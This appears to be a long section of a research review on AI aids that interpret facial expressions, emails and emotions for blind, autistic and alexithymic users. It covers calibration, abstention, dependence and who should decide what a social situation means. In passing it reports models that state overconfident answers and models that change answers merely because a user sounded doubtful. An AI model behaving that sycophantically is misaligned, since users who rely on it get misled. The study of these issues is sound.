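An aid could also report how confident it is, but this helps only if its confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Gemini's confidence was far too high when it described acted German voices. Models may also leave out uncertainty unless someone asks about it. In *Playing telephone with generative models* (2025), neither of two models mentioned any uncertainty when describing a chart. When questioned later, Claude listed some uncertainties, but they were about points it had earlier stated with great certainty.

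In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) compared several ways to communicate doubt. They showed 210 people recordings of someone telling an AI model which puzzle piece to place. Most participants couldn't see the board and had to judge from the model's message whether it had picked the right piece. None reported a visual impairment.

| What participants received | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
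|---|---|---|
| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| The message plus a description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| The description plus hedges that researchers added to wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| The description plus hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

With the original message, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. Hedges helped a great deal when the researchers, who knew the answers, added them to about half of the wrong moves. That isn't possible in real use, where the wrong answers aren't known in advance. When the hedges were based on the model's own uncertainty, participants rejected slightly more wrong moves than with the description alone, but they also rejected so many more right ones that the hedges left them worse off overall.

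When the researchers added similar-looking pieces, the models' error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but their stated uncertainty barely changed. If the same is true of faces, an aid might mistake fear for surprise without expressing any less confidence.

Hedging some answers can also make the others sound more reliable than they are. One participant in Chen and colleagues' study trusted a chart description because it contained no phrases like "perhaps", although it was among those with the most factual errors.

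Blind users disagree about whether they want confidence ratings. An app had told one participant in Alharbi and colleagues' study that her cat was a rattlesnake, and she thought "10% rattlesnake" would at least have been easier to understand. Another wanted ratings to know when to find a human reader. A third objected that an app has no original to compare its answer with. Developers can partly address this by testing the app on examples with known answers, but when the app judges feelings, those answers are themselves uncertain.

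### Declining to answer

Hong and Kacorri's app said "Don't know" when its confidence fell below 0.4 or was spread too widely over the possible items. This happened 216 times, and participants usually rotated the object and tried again. Even so, about a quarter of the names the app did give were wrong.

Abstention helps more when the system's uncertainty is a better predictor of its errors. In the puzzle study, a rule that flagged the more uncertain half of the model's moves would have caught 57% to 68% of the wrong ones, but also 41% to 48% of the right ones. Suppose an aid reads 100 expressions and gets 70 right. If it abstains on 60% of the wrong readings and 45% of the right ones, it will give about 50 answers, of which 38 will be right. Accuracy will rise only from 70% to 76%, and the user will lose half the readings.

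"Don't know" is also less useful for a face than for a can of soup, because the project manager can't turn the director around and try again, and the expression may have changed by the next frame. It could still help her to know that the aid missed the reaction, since she might otherwise take its silence to mean that the director didn't react. The aid could also give its reason for abstaining, such as the face being out of view, so that she knows whether moving the camera might help.

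### Reporting the cue

In the puzzle study, participants accepted 78% of wrong moves without a description of the chosen piece and 57% with one, and the description did not make them reject more right moves. A social perception aid could similarly report "the corners of her mouth went up for about a second" instead of "she is pleased". The user could then weigh the cue against the director's voice and the news she had just heard.

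Descriptions would probably help less with faces than with puzzle pieces. The person giving instructions knew which piece they wanted, so a description of a different piece revealed the mistake. The project manager doesn't know what expression to expect. A report of the cue lets her question the interpretation, but if the aid reports a smile when the director was only starting to speak, the report will mislead her too. The virtual reality test of conversation cues used accurate cues, so it didn't show whether people would notice a false one.

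Some designs let users check an answer themselves. Liu and colleagues built a map that blind people explore with a finger on a laptop's trackpad while they question a chatbot. If the chatbot says a theater is to the northeast, they can move a finger that way and feel whether it is there. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites a related system, ImageExplorer, which let blind people explore the parts of a picture by touch and made them more skeptical of AI errors than reading captions did. An aid could store a face in a similar way, so the user could ask about the mouth and the eyes separately. However, if the same model described every part, one mistake could affect all the descriptions.

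Questioning the aid is a weak check. A model may change its answer merely because the user sounded doubtful, or it may repeat a wrong answer. One of Sakib and colleagues' participants liked being able to ask "Are you sure that's a red shirt?" and have the system correct itself to maroon. But when one of Alharbi and colleagues' participants asked Be My AI whether an object in a photograph was a hiking pole or a white cane, it kept calling the cane a hiking pole.

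The user studies of hedging, abstention and comparison between models used photographs, groceries, charts and puzzle pieces. None tested whether people could catch a wrong report of a living person's expression. Researchers could test this by having blind participants talk with a partner while an aid reports the partner's expressions, with some deliberate errors. They could then compare how many true and false reports participants accept when the aid gives only an interpretation, when it also describes the cue behind the interpretation, and when it sometimes abstains.

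### Asking the observed person

Asking is the most direct way to check an intention, and it doesn't require the user to see anything. But the director may say "I'm fine with it" out of politeness, or may not yet know what she thinks. An employee may also be reluctant to question a boss, and nobody can stop a conversation to ask about every expression.

The wording of the question matters because most anger alerts are likely to be false when anger is rare. If the project manager responds to a false alert by asking "Why are you angry?", she could start an argument. She can reasonably ask "Does the new date cause problems for anyone?" whether or not the alert was right, and the answer will be more useful to her than a label for the director's expression.

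The woman with alexithymia can't use this check in the same way, because she is the person the aid is describing.

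## When does reliance on an aid become harmful dependence?

Reliance on an aid becomes harmful dependence when it leaves users worse off by their own standards, for example if they lose a skill they wanted to keep or can't cope when the aid is unavailable. Daily use alone isn't evidence of such harm. At least one autistic person has described being unable to send an email without ChatGPT, but no published experiment appears to have measured whether social perception aids weaken their users' own abilities, and the closest experiments used fractions and logic puzzles.

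### Four things people call dependence

Suppose the analyst asks a chatbot about every email from his supervisor. A friend who calls him dependent could mean any of four things.

| Meaning | What it would look like for the analyst | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent use | He asks about ten emails a day | A usage log |
| Overreliance | He apologizes because the chatbot wrongly said his supervisor was annoyed | A comparison of the answers he accepted with what his supervisor meant |
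| Loss of unaided skill | He misreads emails that he would have understood a year ago | Tests without the chatbot, then and now, and a comparison group |
| Exposure to failure or withdrawal | The service goes down and he can't answer an urgent message | What he can do during an outage |

Any of these can occur without the others. The analyst could ask the chatbot ten times a day and reject every bad answer. He could also lose a friend because he believed a wrong answer, even if he asked only once that year. Or he could read emails as well as ever but have taken on more work than he can manage without the chatbot.

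Using an aid can even build a skill. In Scientific American's *For Autistic People, AI Companions Offer Promise and Risks*, Elías López, an autistic data analyst, says that practicing conversation with AI companions has made him more confident with colleagues and friends.

*Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency Scale* (2026) distinguishes instrumental reliance (using a language model to get tasks done) from instrumental dependence (needing it for tasks one could previously do alone). The distinction applies better to the analyst than to the blind project manager, who could never see the director nod and so cannot lose that ability.

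### Why a cane is different from an interpretation

Using a white cane every day is not harmful. Taking it away would make walking slower and more dangerous because the cane is useful, not because it has weakened the user. The same is true of a hearing aid. Few people would call someone dependent for wearing glasses every day. Many disabled people don't see doing everything alone as the goal.

An aid that reports a nod is fairly similar to a cane, but one that interprets the nod is less so. Cane users find out at once if the cane misses a step, but the analyst may never learn that a chatbot was wrong about his supervisor's mood. Cane users also decide for themselves what to do when they feel a curb. A chatbot that says "she is annoyed" takes over some of the judgment the analyst might otherwise have practiced.

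An interpretation can also change the situation it describes. If the analyst believes that his supervisor is annoyed and starts avoiding her, she may become annoyed. Unlike a cane, a chatbot depends on a company's servers, and the company can change it overnight. Hearing aids fall between the two, since many now suppress background noise and may remove a sound the wearer wanted to hear.

Losing a skill is not always harmful. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if people need that skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. The ability to understand a supervisor could be such a skill. But an autistic worker might gladly stop decoding hints in emails and save the energy for friends.

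An aid could weaken a related skill even when it supplies something its user never had. In the virtual-reality test, blind and low-vision people had evidently learned a lot from voices alone. If the project manager stopped listening for hesitation because her earpiece reported nods, she might get worse at hearing it.

### What autistic users say about ChatGPT

For *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words*, Renkai Ma and colleagues (2026) collected 3,984 posts about ChatGPT and autism, written on Reddit, X and Tumblr between January 2023 and September 2025. They describe the posts as coming from self-identified autistic users. But the total includes some posts about other people, such as an autistic husband, that they later removed, so the number of first-person accounts is somewhat lower.

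Some users said that, besides interpreting and rewriting messages, ChatGPT helped them get started on a task by organizing a jumble of thoughts they had typed in. One person told ChatGPT that they were autistic and overwhelmed at a public pool, and said the reply helped. Users also liked that they didn't have to mask, or could work through difficult emotions without burdening people they loved.

One user described becoming dependent on this help. They got good results with ChatGPT, so they used it more and more, until "I couldn't even send an email without running through ChatGPT". They felt that algorithms were interacting with other people through them, and said it "felt like the ultimate masking".

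Ma and colleagues interpret this as "functional atrophy", meaning that the ability weakened through lack of use. That may be right, but the user might instead have lost confidence in a skill they still had, or come to expect more polished emails from themselves. Practice would help with a weakened skill, while a workplace that accepted blunt emails might help more with the other two problems. Whatever the cause, the dependence was harmful by the user's own standards, because they disliked what had happened to them.

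These posts can't establish how common such experiences are or whether ChatGPT caused them. Nobody measured how well the person wrote emails before using it. The search also missed people who use ChatGPT without posting about it, and probably most people who don't communicate easily in writing. Ma and colleagues couldn't confirm that the writers were autistic or that they had written the posts without AI.

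The researchers labeled 239 distinct ideas about benefits and 50 about risks. These counts don't measure how often posts mentioned benefits or risks, because a single idea could appear in one post or in hundreds.

### Evidence from general users

Three other studies from 2026 cover larger or more varied groups, but none is specifically about disabled users, so their results may not apply to people who use an aid because of blindness, autism or alexithymia.

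Sharma and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that were not their own, or act against their values. The most common severe risk, a distorted view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

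The beliefs Claude most often risked distorting were about what another person thought or felt, which is also what a social perception aid interprets. Some users asked for complete romantic messages, sent them with little or no change, and came back for the next one.

The 8% figure counts conversations that could go wrong. The researchers found signs that users had actually acted against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million. In some of these, users had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true number may be higher, because most people who regret a message won't return to the same conversation to say so. It could also be lower, because even a few false alarms per 10,000 conversations would greatly inflate such a small figure.

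User ratings are a poor early warning because people rated conversations with moderate or severe risks more favorably than average. They gave lower ratings when there were signs that they had acted against their values.

Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Of these, 74 agreed that they felt dependent. They typically used a chatbot several times a day, while the others used one several times a week. Session length did not clearly differ between the two groups. The 74 tended to disagree with statements from existing dependence questionnaires, such as that they could not bear to lose access, so those questionnaires may miss what these users meant by dependence.

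Some participants delegated social and emotional judgments. One felt they had to consult a chatbot before making any decision, and another used one to work out their own emotional state. Someone else described an acquaintance who couldn't communicate without asking a chatbot what to say. Participants felt that abilities were fading, but Milton and colleagues did not test whether they were. One person felt almost helpless without a chatbot even though they knew they could learn without it, which sounds more like lost confidence than lost skill.

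In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) define emotional overreliance as reliance on AI for emotional support that becomes more intense, compulsive or exclusive, or reduces the user's autonomy. This differs from accepting a wrong answer because comfort can't be checked for correctness. Of 114 conversation histories donated by users of the companion chatbots Replika and Character.AI, 63.2% contained at least one behavior the researchers associate with emotional overreliance, but only 10.5% contained evidence of harm linked to the AI.

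The first figure is high partly because the behaviors include sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion, which needn't be a problem. In 13 of the histories, users let the AI settle emotional questions, such as whether they were overthinking a relationship. This is the behavior most relevant to a social perception aid. Nguyen and colleagues could see when such behavior and harm appeared together, but not whether one caused the other. The transcripts also wouldn't show harm that users never mentioned.

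### How to test for lost skill

To test whether an aid weakens a skill, researchers can measure people's unaided performance before and after they use the aid for a few months. They also need a comparison group that never gets the aid, because people may improve with practice or get worse for unrelated reasons.

Suppose researchers show autistic workers a set of messages, ask what each sender meant, and check the answers with the senders. One group uses an aid for three months while the other practices without it. The invented figures below show the share of messages each group understands correctly.

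| Group | Before, without aid | During | After, without aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the aid | 60% | 80% with aid | 58% |
| Practices without it | 60% | 63% without aid | 66% |

The first group's score falls by 22 percentage points when the aid is removed, but most of this is not lost skill. The group is only 2 points below where it started. The other group improved by 6 points over the same period, so the estimated effect on unaided skill is:

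(58 − 60) − (66 − 60) = −8 points

Of those 8 points, 2 are a decline and 6 are an improvement that the first group missed. Without a comparison group, the researchers would have noticed only the decline.

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends partly on how often the aid is available. A worker who has it for a share q of messages will understand 80q + 58(1 − q) percent of them. When q is above 8/22, or about 36%, this exceeds the 66% that someone who had practiced without the aid would understand. A worker who can use the aid for most emails would therefore understand more messages overall. But the messages they read without it might be the important ones, and the calculation leaves out how tired each worker is by evening.

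Trattner (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* for tools that help people check factual claims. The "tool-removal cost" is the immediate difference between working with and without a tool. It would be large for a cane, and it doesn't indicate lost skill. To find a lasting effect, researchers have to wait and then test people on new material. Trattner also recommends a second comparison group that does something unrelated, since an aid could teach less than ordinary practice but more than no practice.

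Experiments of this kind have had mixed results, and none were about social cues. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 adults logic puzzles before, during and after a period when some could exchange points for a hint from a simulated AI. All groups became faster at solving puzzles unaided. The group without AI improved by 1.95 correct placements a minute, and the group that could get hints for few points improved by 1.32. The evidence for that difference is weak, and all groups were about equally accurate at the end. People offered those hints may therefore have learned less, but they did not lose the skill they started with.

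Wu and colleagues also found that people scored higher while using AI than they later did alone. A developer who treats users' aided scores as evidence of learning could therefore overestimate how well they would do without the aid.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, in which 585 people solved fraction problems. Some were given GPT-5, which was then removed without warning. They solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for people who had never had it. Those who had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain that gap. The session lasted about 15 minutes, and some participants may have done worse because they were annoyed to lose the AI, so the result doesn't show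 a lasting loss of ability.

Longer studies lack a suitable comparison group. Trattner describes a study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before their hospitals introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the hospitals could have contributed. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people who used a chatbot to judge whether information was true. Their accuracy on new items, measured straight after they used the chatbot, fell over four weeks, but the study had no group that went without AI.

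Interviews in *From Content to Strategy* (2026) suggest the opposite for communication. People who found AI helpful in their relationships tended to use it less over time, and some said this was because they had learned to communicate well on their own. The researchers didn't test whether they had, but communication is closer than fractions to what the analyst wants to learn.

### Asking for the user's guess first

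Designers can add friction, an extra step that makes users think before they accept an answer. For example, the chatbot could ask the analyst what he thinks his supervisor meant before giving its answer. He would get some practice, and he could later check whether the chatbot's answers were better than his.

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six kinds of friction with 24 people doing short writing tasks. One made users draft their own response before the chatbot replied, and another limited the chatbot to one sentence at a time. All six made the tasks take more time and effort, but also made people feel the writing was more their own. The same friction could help or get in the way, depending on what the person was trying to do.

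Friction doesn't always add mental effort. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested 214 people reviewing an AI's plans for writing tasks. Questions about the assumptions behind a plan reduced overreliance without increasing mental load. Adding "what if" questions didn't improve the result, although participants thought those were more helpful. A social perception aid could similarly ask the user whether a short email from a particular person usually means annoyance, but nobody has tested whether that would help.

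Ma and colleagues propose friction for autistic users too, such as having them outline a task before ChatGPT starts on it, because they worry that users will otherwise stop practicing planning. But many of the people in their study turned to ChatGPT because they couldn't get started, and a compulsory outline would put that obstacle back. An exercise would also delay the answer that a person overwhelmed at a public pool needs.

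If the analyst checks 20 messages a day and spends 45 seconds guessing at each, he does 15 extra minutes of the work that was already exhausting him. The autistic workers who tried GPT-4 disliked being asked extra questions, so some users might abandon an aid that always asked them to guess first. In a live meeting, the project manager would have no time to guess before the answer came through her earpiece.

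Young adults interviewed for *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), also general users, wanted AI tools for coping with emotions to give less help as their skills grew. One suggested that the AI stop responding when a user kept asking the same question. That could suit someone practicing a skill, but repetition alone doesn't show whether the user is avoiding practice or having a bad week. The analyst could instead turn guessing on for routine emails and off when he is tired.

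### When a tool changes or disappears

Losing access to a tool can harm users even if they have lost no skill by relying on it. Google Glass headsets kept working after support ended, but devices that need a company's servers may stop working. Moxie, which Scientific American describes as an AI robot for teaching social skills to autistic children, relied on such servers. In December 2024 its maker, Embodied, announced that it was closing and that the robots would probably stop working. The company later offered owners software to run them from a home computer.

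A change to an aid's model can be harder to notice than a robot's shutdown. Suppose the project manager has learned that her aid often mistakes one colleague's stern resting face for anger. An update might fix that error and introduce another, and her old correction would then mislead her. She would need to be told about the update and to retest the aid on people she knows.

People can also lose access to a tool because of prices or usage limits. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. After complaints, it restored the model only for paying subscribers, so people on the free version lost a model they were used to. Some of the heavily reliant users in Sharma and colleagues' study were distressed about limits on how many messages they could send.

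Losing an AI companion can also cause emotional distress. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which some users of Soulmate, a companion app, reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping after it shut down. In their own data, one user complained that an AI partner no longer sent the messages and poems it used to send. The analyst may feel no such attachment to a chatbot that explains emails, but he could still miss a deadline without it.

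Giving up AI can also benefit people. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), general users who stopped using AI became less lonely and spent more time with other people, possibly because they went back to asking people for everyday help. The analyst might likewise ask a colleague about the email if he has one he trusts, but several of the autistic workers who tried GPT-4 had no such colleague.

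The analyst could find out how an outage would affect him by going without the chatbot on a quiet day. If he gets through his email slowly but safely, an outage would be a nuisance. If he can't answer at all, he needs a backup, such as a second service, a few saved replies or a person he can call.

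## Who should decide what a social situation means?

No single party should decide everything. Interpretive authority is the right to decide what a situation, or one's own feeling, means. A recording can show whether the director frowned, the director is usually the best judge of what she felt, and the project manager should decide what to do about it. Disputes over interpretive authority often start when someone who can answer one of these questions claims to have answered the others too.

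### Facts, meanings and decisions

Suppose the project manager's earpiece reports that the director frowned because she is unhappy about the delay, and suggests offering an earlier date. Whether the director frowned is a question of fact, and a sighted colleague can answer it better than she can, because she couldn't see her own face and might sincerely deny frowning.

The director has a much stronger claim to say what her frown meant, but even she can't settle everything about it. If she frowned because of a headache, she wasn't expressing disapproval. But if everyone at the table took the frown as a warning and stopped talking, it still changed the meeting, even if she corrects their impression later.

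The project manager should decide what to do next, because she knows whether she would rather defend the launch date or keep the peace. The director, as her boss, can refuse a later launch, but that authority doesn't entitle her to decide what the project manager should want, and it doesn't make her right about what her own frown meant.

### What each party knows

Five parties could claim some authority over a situation like this, and each has information that the others lack.

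| Party | What it can contribute | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| User | Their aims, their history with the person, and what they can bear to do | May miss the cue or misjudge the intention |
| Observed person | What they felt or meant, and what else happened that day | May not know how they came across, or may hide the truth |
| Clinician or coach | How similar plans turned out for other people | Has rarely seen this workplace or this supervisor |
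| Majority norm in the training data | How most people would probably read the cue | Misdescribes people who differ from the majority |
| Developer | How the aid works and which errors it made in tests | Knows nothing about this particular meeting |

The majority norm is an odd candidate because nobody can question it or ask for its reasons. It is still useful to the analyst if his supervisor follows it. Developers know least about the situation but have a great deal of influence, since they choose the labels, the default tone and when the aid declines to answer.

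Much of that influence comes through preference training, in which people compare replies and the developer adjusts the model toward the ones those people prefer. *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026) argues that this builds majority norms into models and penalizes neurodivergent ways of communicating. It adds that models asked to write as an autistic person tend to produce stereotypes about deficits and leave out the frustration, dark humor and criticism of institutions found in autistic people's own writing.

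### Could a better machine settle the meaning?

Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, argues that greater accuracy would not give a machine the final say. He starts by treating the meaning of an expression as the spread of labels that people would give it under fixed instructions. In his example, two of five people label a text "confused", two "disappointed" and one "neutral". One way to measure their disagreement is:

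disagreement = 1 − (sum of the squared shares)

When a panel splits 40%, 40% and 20% among three labels, its disagreement score is 1 − (0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²), or 0.64. If the wider population were split the same way, two people chosen at random would pick different labels 64% of the time. Asking more people would measure the split more precisely but would not remove it. Small panels tend to understate disagreement. If the population were evenly split between two labels, the true score would be 0.5, but panels of five would give 0.4 on average. When a model answers "confused" with high confidence, its user can't see that people disagree about the label.

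Inoshita then adds that if a system cannot in principle recover something, nobody should treat its output as the authoritative answer. He concludes that the person having the emotion should have the final say by default, because that person knows the context best and a wrong label from outside can distort how people understand themselves. He doesn't claim that the person is always right.

The conclusion is reasonable, but its support comes mostly from the points about context and harm, and little from the mathematics. The mathematics measures disagreement among observers, who might be evenly split over whether a woman is annoyed even when she knows that she is. Lasting disagreement can also be measured with enough observers, so a machine could recover it.

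These arguments also favor the person who has the feeling, who is often not the user. In the meeting, Inoshita's argument supports the director's account of her own mood over the earpiece's reading and the project manager's. Before the family dinner, it supports the woman with alexithymia, whose first-person authority doesn't depend on how reliably she observes her feelings.

### Whose judgment should come first?

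Some practitioners put sound advice first. The job coach who disagreed with autistic workers about GPT-4's advice had seen what happens when people act on bad plans. A worker who likes an answer may be unable to tell that following it could get him fired, so his satisfaction is weak evidence that the advice is good. However, whether advice is sound depends on the person's goal. Advice that is sound for keeping a job may be poor for someone who would rather leave than keep pretending to enjoy small talk.

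Many disability scholars start with the user's aims. Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026), in *From Autonomy to Sovereignty*, propose replacing the question "Can they do it?" with "Do they get to decide?" They draw partly on experience with assistive technology, where professionals and insurers have often defined success for the people who use it. They describe a smartwatch system meant to make children more autonomous by reducing their parents' involvement, even when the children preferred to work with their parents. The system could have met its designers' goal while overriding the children's wishes.

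A third view is that no party settles a shared meaning alone. It draws on symbolic interactionism, a sociological tradition which holds that meanings arise as people respond to one another. If the supervisor writes "Fine", the analyst asks whether Thursday is soon enough, and she answers "Thursday's great", their exchange has made the first message friendlier than it was on its own. An aid that tells the analyst what "Fine" means before he replies treats the meaning as settled while the two of them are still working it out. But negotiation favors the person with more power. A supervisor can insist that a cruel remark was a joke, and an employee who needs the job may have to agree.

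These views conflict less than they seem to, because the coach mostly knows about consequences, the scholars mostly care about goals, and the interactionists mostly describe meaning. They do conflict when a user wants to do something that the coach expects to end badly. Even if the coach is right about the outcome, that does not settle whether the risk is worth taking.

### Wrongs done to people as knowers

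The philosopher Miranda Fricker called wrongs done to people in their capacity as knowers "epistemic injustice". *Equity Bias* (2026) applies her 2007 account to AI and describes two forms. Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker too little credibility. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people lack the shared concepts to make sense of an experience, as did women who were harassed at work before the term "sexual harassment" existed.

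An aid could contribute to testimonial injustice. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) notes that this can arise when people rank an algorithm's credibility above a person's. For example, an autistic employee might say she wasn't angry in a meeting, but her manager might believe the software's "angry" label because he assumes that autistic people don't understand their own feelings. If he trusted the label only because the software had a good record, and not out of prejudice, he might be misjudging the evidence without committing this injustice.

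*Equity Bias* says that AI systems themselves commit both wrongs, which stretches Fricker's idea. A camera that mislabels a face in poor light has no prejudice against the person. The injustice more plausibly lies in how people built the system or in whom they chose to believe afterwards.

Autistic people have already supplied some of the missing concepts. Milton, who named the double empathy problem, is autistic. A current chatbot can explain the term but may still describe the analyst's direct email as a "tone problem" without mentioning that his supervisor might have misread it. Since the concept isn't missing from the model, this is closer to what *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026), following the philosopher Kristie Dotson, calls contributory injustice, in which others dismiss marginalized people's interpretations or force them into the dominant framework.

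The observed person can suffer a related wrong. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness* also lists epistemic objectification, which means treating someone as a source of information and ignoring their own perspective. Looking at the director's face doesn't by itself wrong her in this way, since sighted colleagues do it all the time. But if she explains that she had a headache and the project manager trusts the earpiece anyway, with no reason to doubt her, the manager is treating her as a source of data and ignoring what she says about herself.

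### Do models impose non-autistic norms?

Two 2026 studies suggest that older models did carry assumptions about autism, though they didn't simply tell autistic people to act like everyone else.

In *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations*, Park, Beltran and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini play four college students working on a group assignment. One student in each simulation was autistic, and the others knew it. The researchers ran 120 simulations, and each character was autistic in 30 of them. After every conversation, they had the model answer interview questions as each character.

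The non-autistic characters reported difficulties in 58% of their answers about an autistic partner and 43% about a non-autistic one. The question didn't mention autism, which makes this the fairest comparison in the study. Other questions were directly about autism and may have prompted the expected answer. In those, autistic characters blamed difficulties on their partner not being autistic 76% of the time, while non-autistic characters blamed autism 35% of the time. The written answers portrayed autistic students as needing reassurance, patience and frequent checking, and as grateful for them.

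Park and colleagues conclude that the model treats autistic people as socially dependent. Their evidence is fairly good, but it comes from one small model simulating invented students. They didn't test what advice the model would give an autistic user. The model's responses also included requests for the non-autistic students to communicate more clearly, which supporters of the double empathy view often make. The responses sometimes mentioned that non-autistic people rely on hints, but presented this mainly as something autistic students struggle with. They described only the autistic students as needing accommodation.

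In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested the advice that AI models give. They collected 345,000 responses from six models released in 2024 and 2025, asking each to choose between two actions. In one scenario, coworkers invite a tired user out for drinks, and the user asks whether to decline and rest or go and bond with the team. They first checked that stating a trait stereotypically associated with autism, such as being introverted, changed the models' choices. They then tested whether saying "I'm autistic" shifted those choices in the same direction.

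For four of the 12 stereotypes, most of the models changed their advice when a user disclosed autism. They more often recommended avoiding social events, confrontations, new experiences and romance, which is almost the opposite of pressure to fit in. Wohn and colleagues interviewed 11 autistic people, some of whom found the advice affirming while others found it infantilizing.

Both reactions make sense. One user may badly want permission to go home, while another may be lonely after turning down every invitation for a year. A diagnosis alone doesn't distinguish them. The test gave the models only two options, so it may exaggerate how they would respond in an open conversation, which would allow clarifying questions. It still reveals a problem that disclosing a diagnosis can't fix, because a model's advice can replace a non-autistic norm with a stereotype of autism and still not reflect what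 the user wants.

### Using a norm without accepting it

The worry about automated masking is that a chatbot will hide its user's autistic way of communicating without any effort from the user. Researchers often raise concerns of this kind. Of the 102 papers on AI and the self reviewed in *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), 62 discussed risks to identity, authorship or how people see themselves. That figure counts papers that raised a concern, so it doesn't show how many users have been harmed.

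An example from a user quoted in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* shows why the worry is hard to judge. A colleague had answered the user's repeated requests with a vague "later", and the user's customers were furious. The user wanted to say so bluntly, but ChatGPT wrote a calm message explaining that the user's part of the system was working and asking the colleague to take the lead on a fix.

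Ma and colleagues count such rewriting as a benefit, because it protects people's professional standing without the exhaustion of masking, and as a risk, because it favors non-autistic norms. It can be both. A defendant can learn how to address a judge without admiring the court's customs. Similarly, an autistic worker may want to know that many managers would find a message rude, and use that knowledge to get a repair done, while still thinking the managers are too sensitive. Withholding the information would leave the norm in place, and the worker would suffer for not knowing it.

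This reply is weaker when the user has little choice. Someone who will lose their job unless they sound cheerful may sincerely want help sounding cheerful, but that doesn't make the demand fair. How the aid describes the norm also matters. "Your manager may read this as rude" is a prediction the user can check and use, while "This is rude" presents the majority's reaction as a fact about the message.

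The rewriting can also change the content of a message. The calm version, as Ma and colleagues quote it, no longer mentions that the user had already asked three times that week. If the dispute later reached a manager, that might be the detail the user needed most.

### Moving the work to the non-autistic side

Another response to the double empathy problem is to train non-autistic people. In *NeuroBridge*, they chat with an AI character who is direct and takes language literally. The user writes a message, then picks one of three versions the software offers. If the user asks "Is there a way to speed this up?", the character asks whether they want a yes-or-no answer or a list of methods. The user then gets an explanation of both readings. Three autistic advisers reviewed the design and suggested the clarifying question, because they said they would ask rather than guess.

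Twelve non-autistic people tried it. On average they gave 5.8 out of 7 to the statement that it helped them recognize differences in communication, and all of them agreed that autism is a social difference that others need to understand. They answered these questions only afterwards, so the study can't show how much their views changed. One participant concluded that the character's reading comprehension was "a bit below average", which is the opposite of the intended lesson.

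Some participants also doubted that anyone could misunderstand a simple emoji, but the advisers had said that context could make even a simple one confusing. The advisers had better grounds for their judgment, although three students from one university can't speak for all autistic people. Most participants thought the portrayal of autism was accurate. Those who knew little about autism trusted it especially readily, though they were also the least able to check it.

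In *NeuroWise* (Tang, Mo and colleagues, 2026), 30 non-autistic adults chatted with Alex, a simulated autistic partner. In the scenario, they had just disrupted Alex's Friday pizza night by bringing home Thai food. Half of them saw a bar showing Alex's stress, explanations of what Alex might be experiencing, and suggestions for what to say. The other half, the comparison group, had only the conversation.

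The researchers measured how much participants blamed autistic people for communication problems, using two statements rated from 1 to 7. Agreement fell by 0.63 points with the coaching and rose by 0.30 without it (p = 0.02). The rise suggests that a difficult conversation, without help understanding it, might make people blame autistic people more, which would be a concern for training that relies on exposure alone. This is tentative because the measure used only two statements and each group had 15 people. The coached group also finished in a median of 8 turns instead of 11. Tang and colleagues report this as 37% fewer turns, but the difference between those medians is 27%.

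The software calculated Alex's stress by sorting each message into categories such as "validation" or "pressure" and moving the stress bar by a set amount, so participants may partly have learned to write messages that scored well. Alex was not a real person who could correct the explanation. Both Alex and the coaching ran on GPT-4o-mini, the model that Park and colleagues found portrayed autistic people as socially dependent. Tang and colleagues say that future work must involve autistic collaborators. Until it does, a tool meant to correct non-autistic people's guesses about autistic minds is replacing those guesses with a model's.

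### Relational sovereignty

Jang and colleagues propose the idea of relational sovereignty, a disabled person's recognized power to choose when to act alone or with help, and on what terms. This way of thinking about help doesn't treat doing things alone as the goal. They developed it by starting with 605 papers on the social side of accessibility and closely analyzing 90 of them, published between 2011 and 2025. They acknowledge borrowing the word "sovereignty" from Indigenous movements for self-government.

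The idea has two axes. One runs from independence (acting without direct human help) to interdependence (acting with other people). The other runs from conditional, where someone else sets the terms, to recognized, where other people and institutions uphold the person's own choices.

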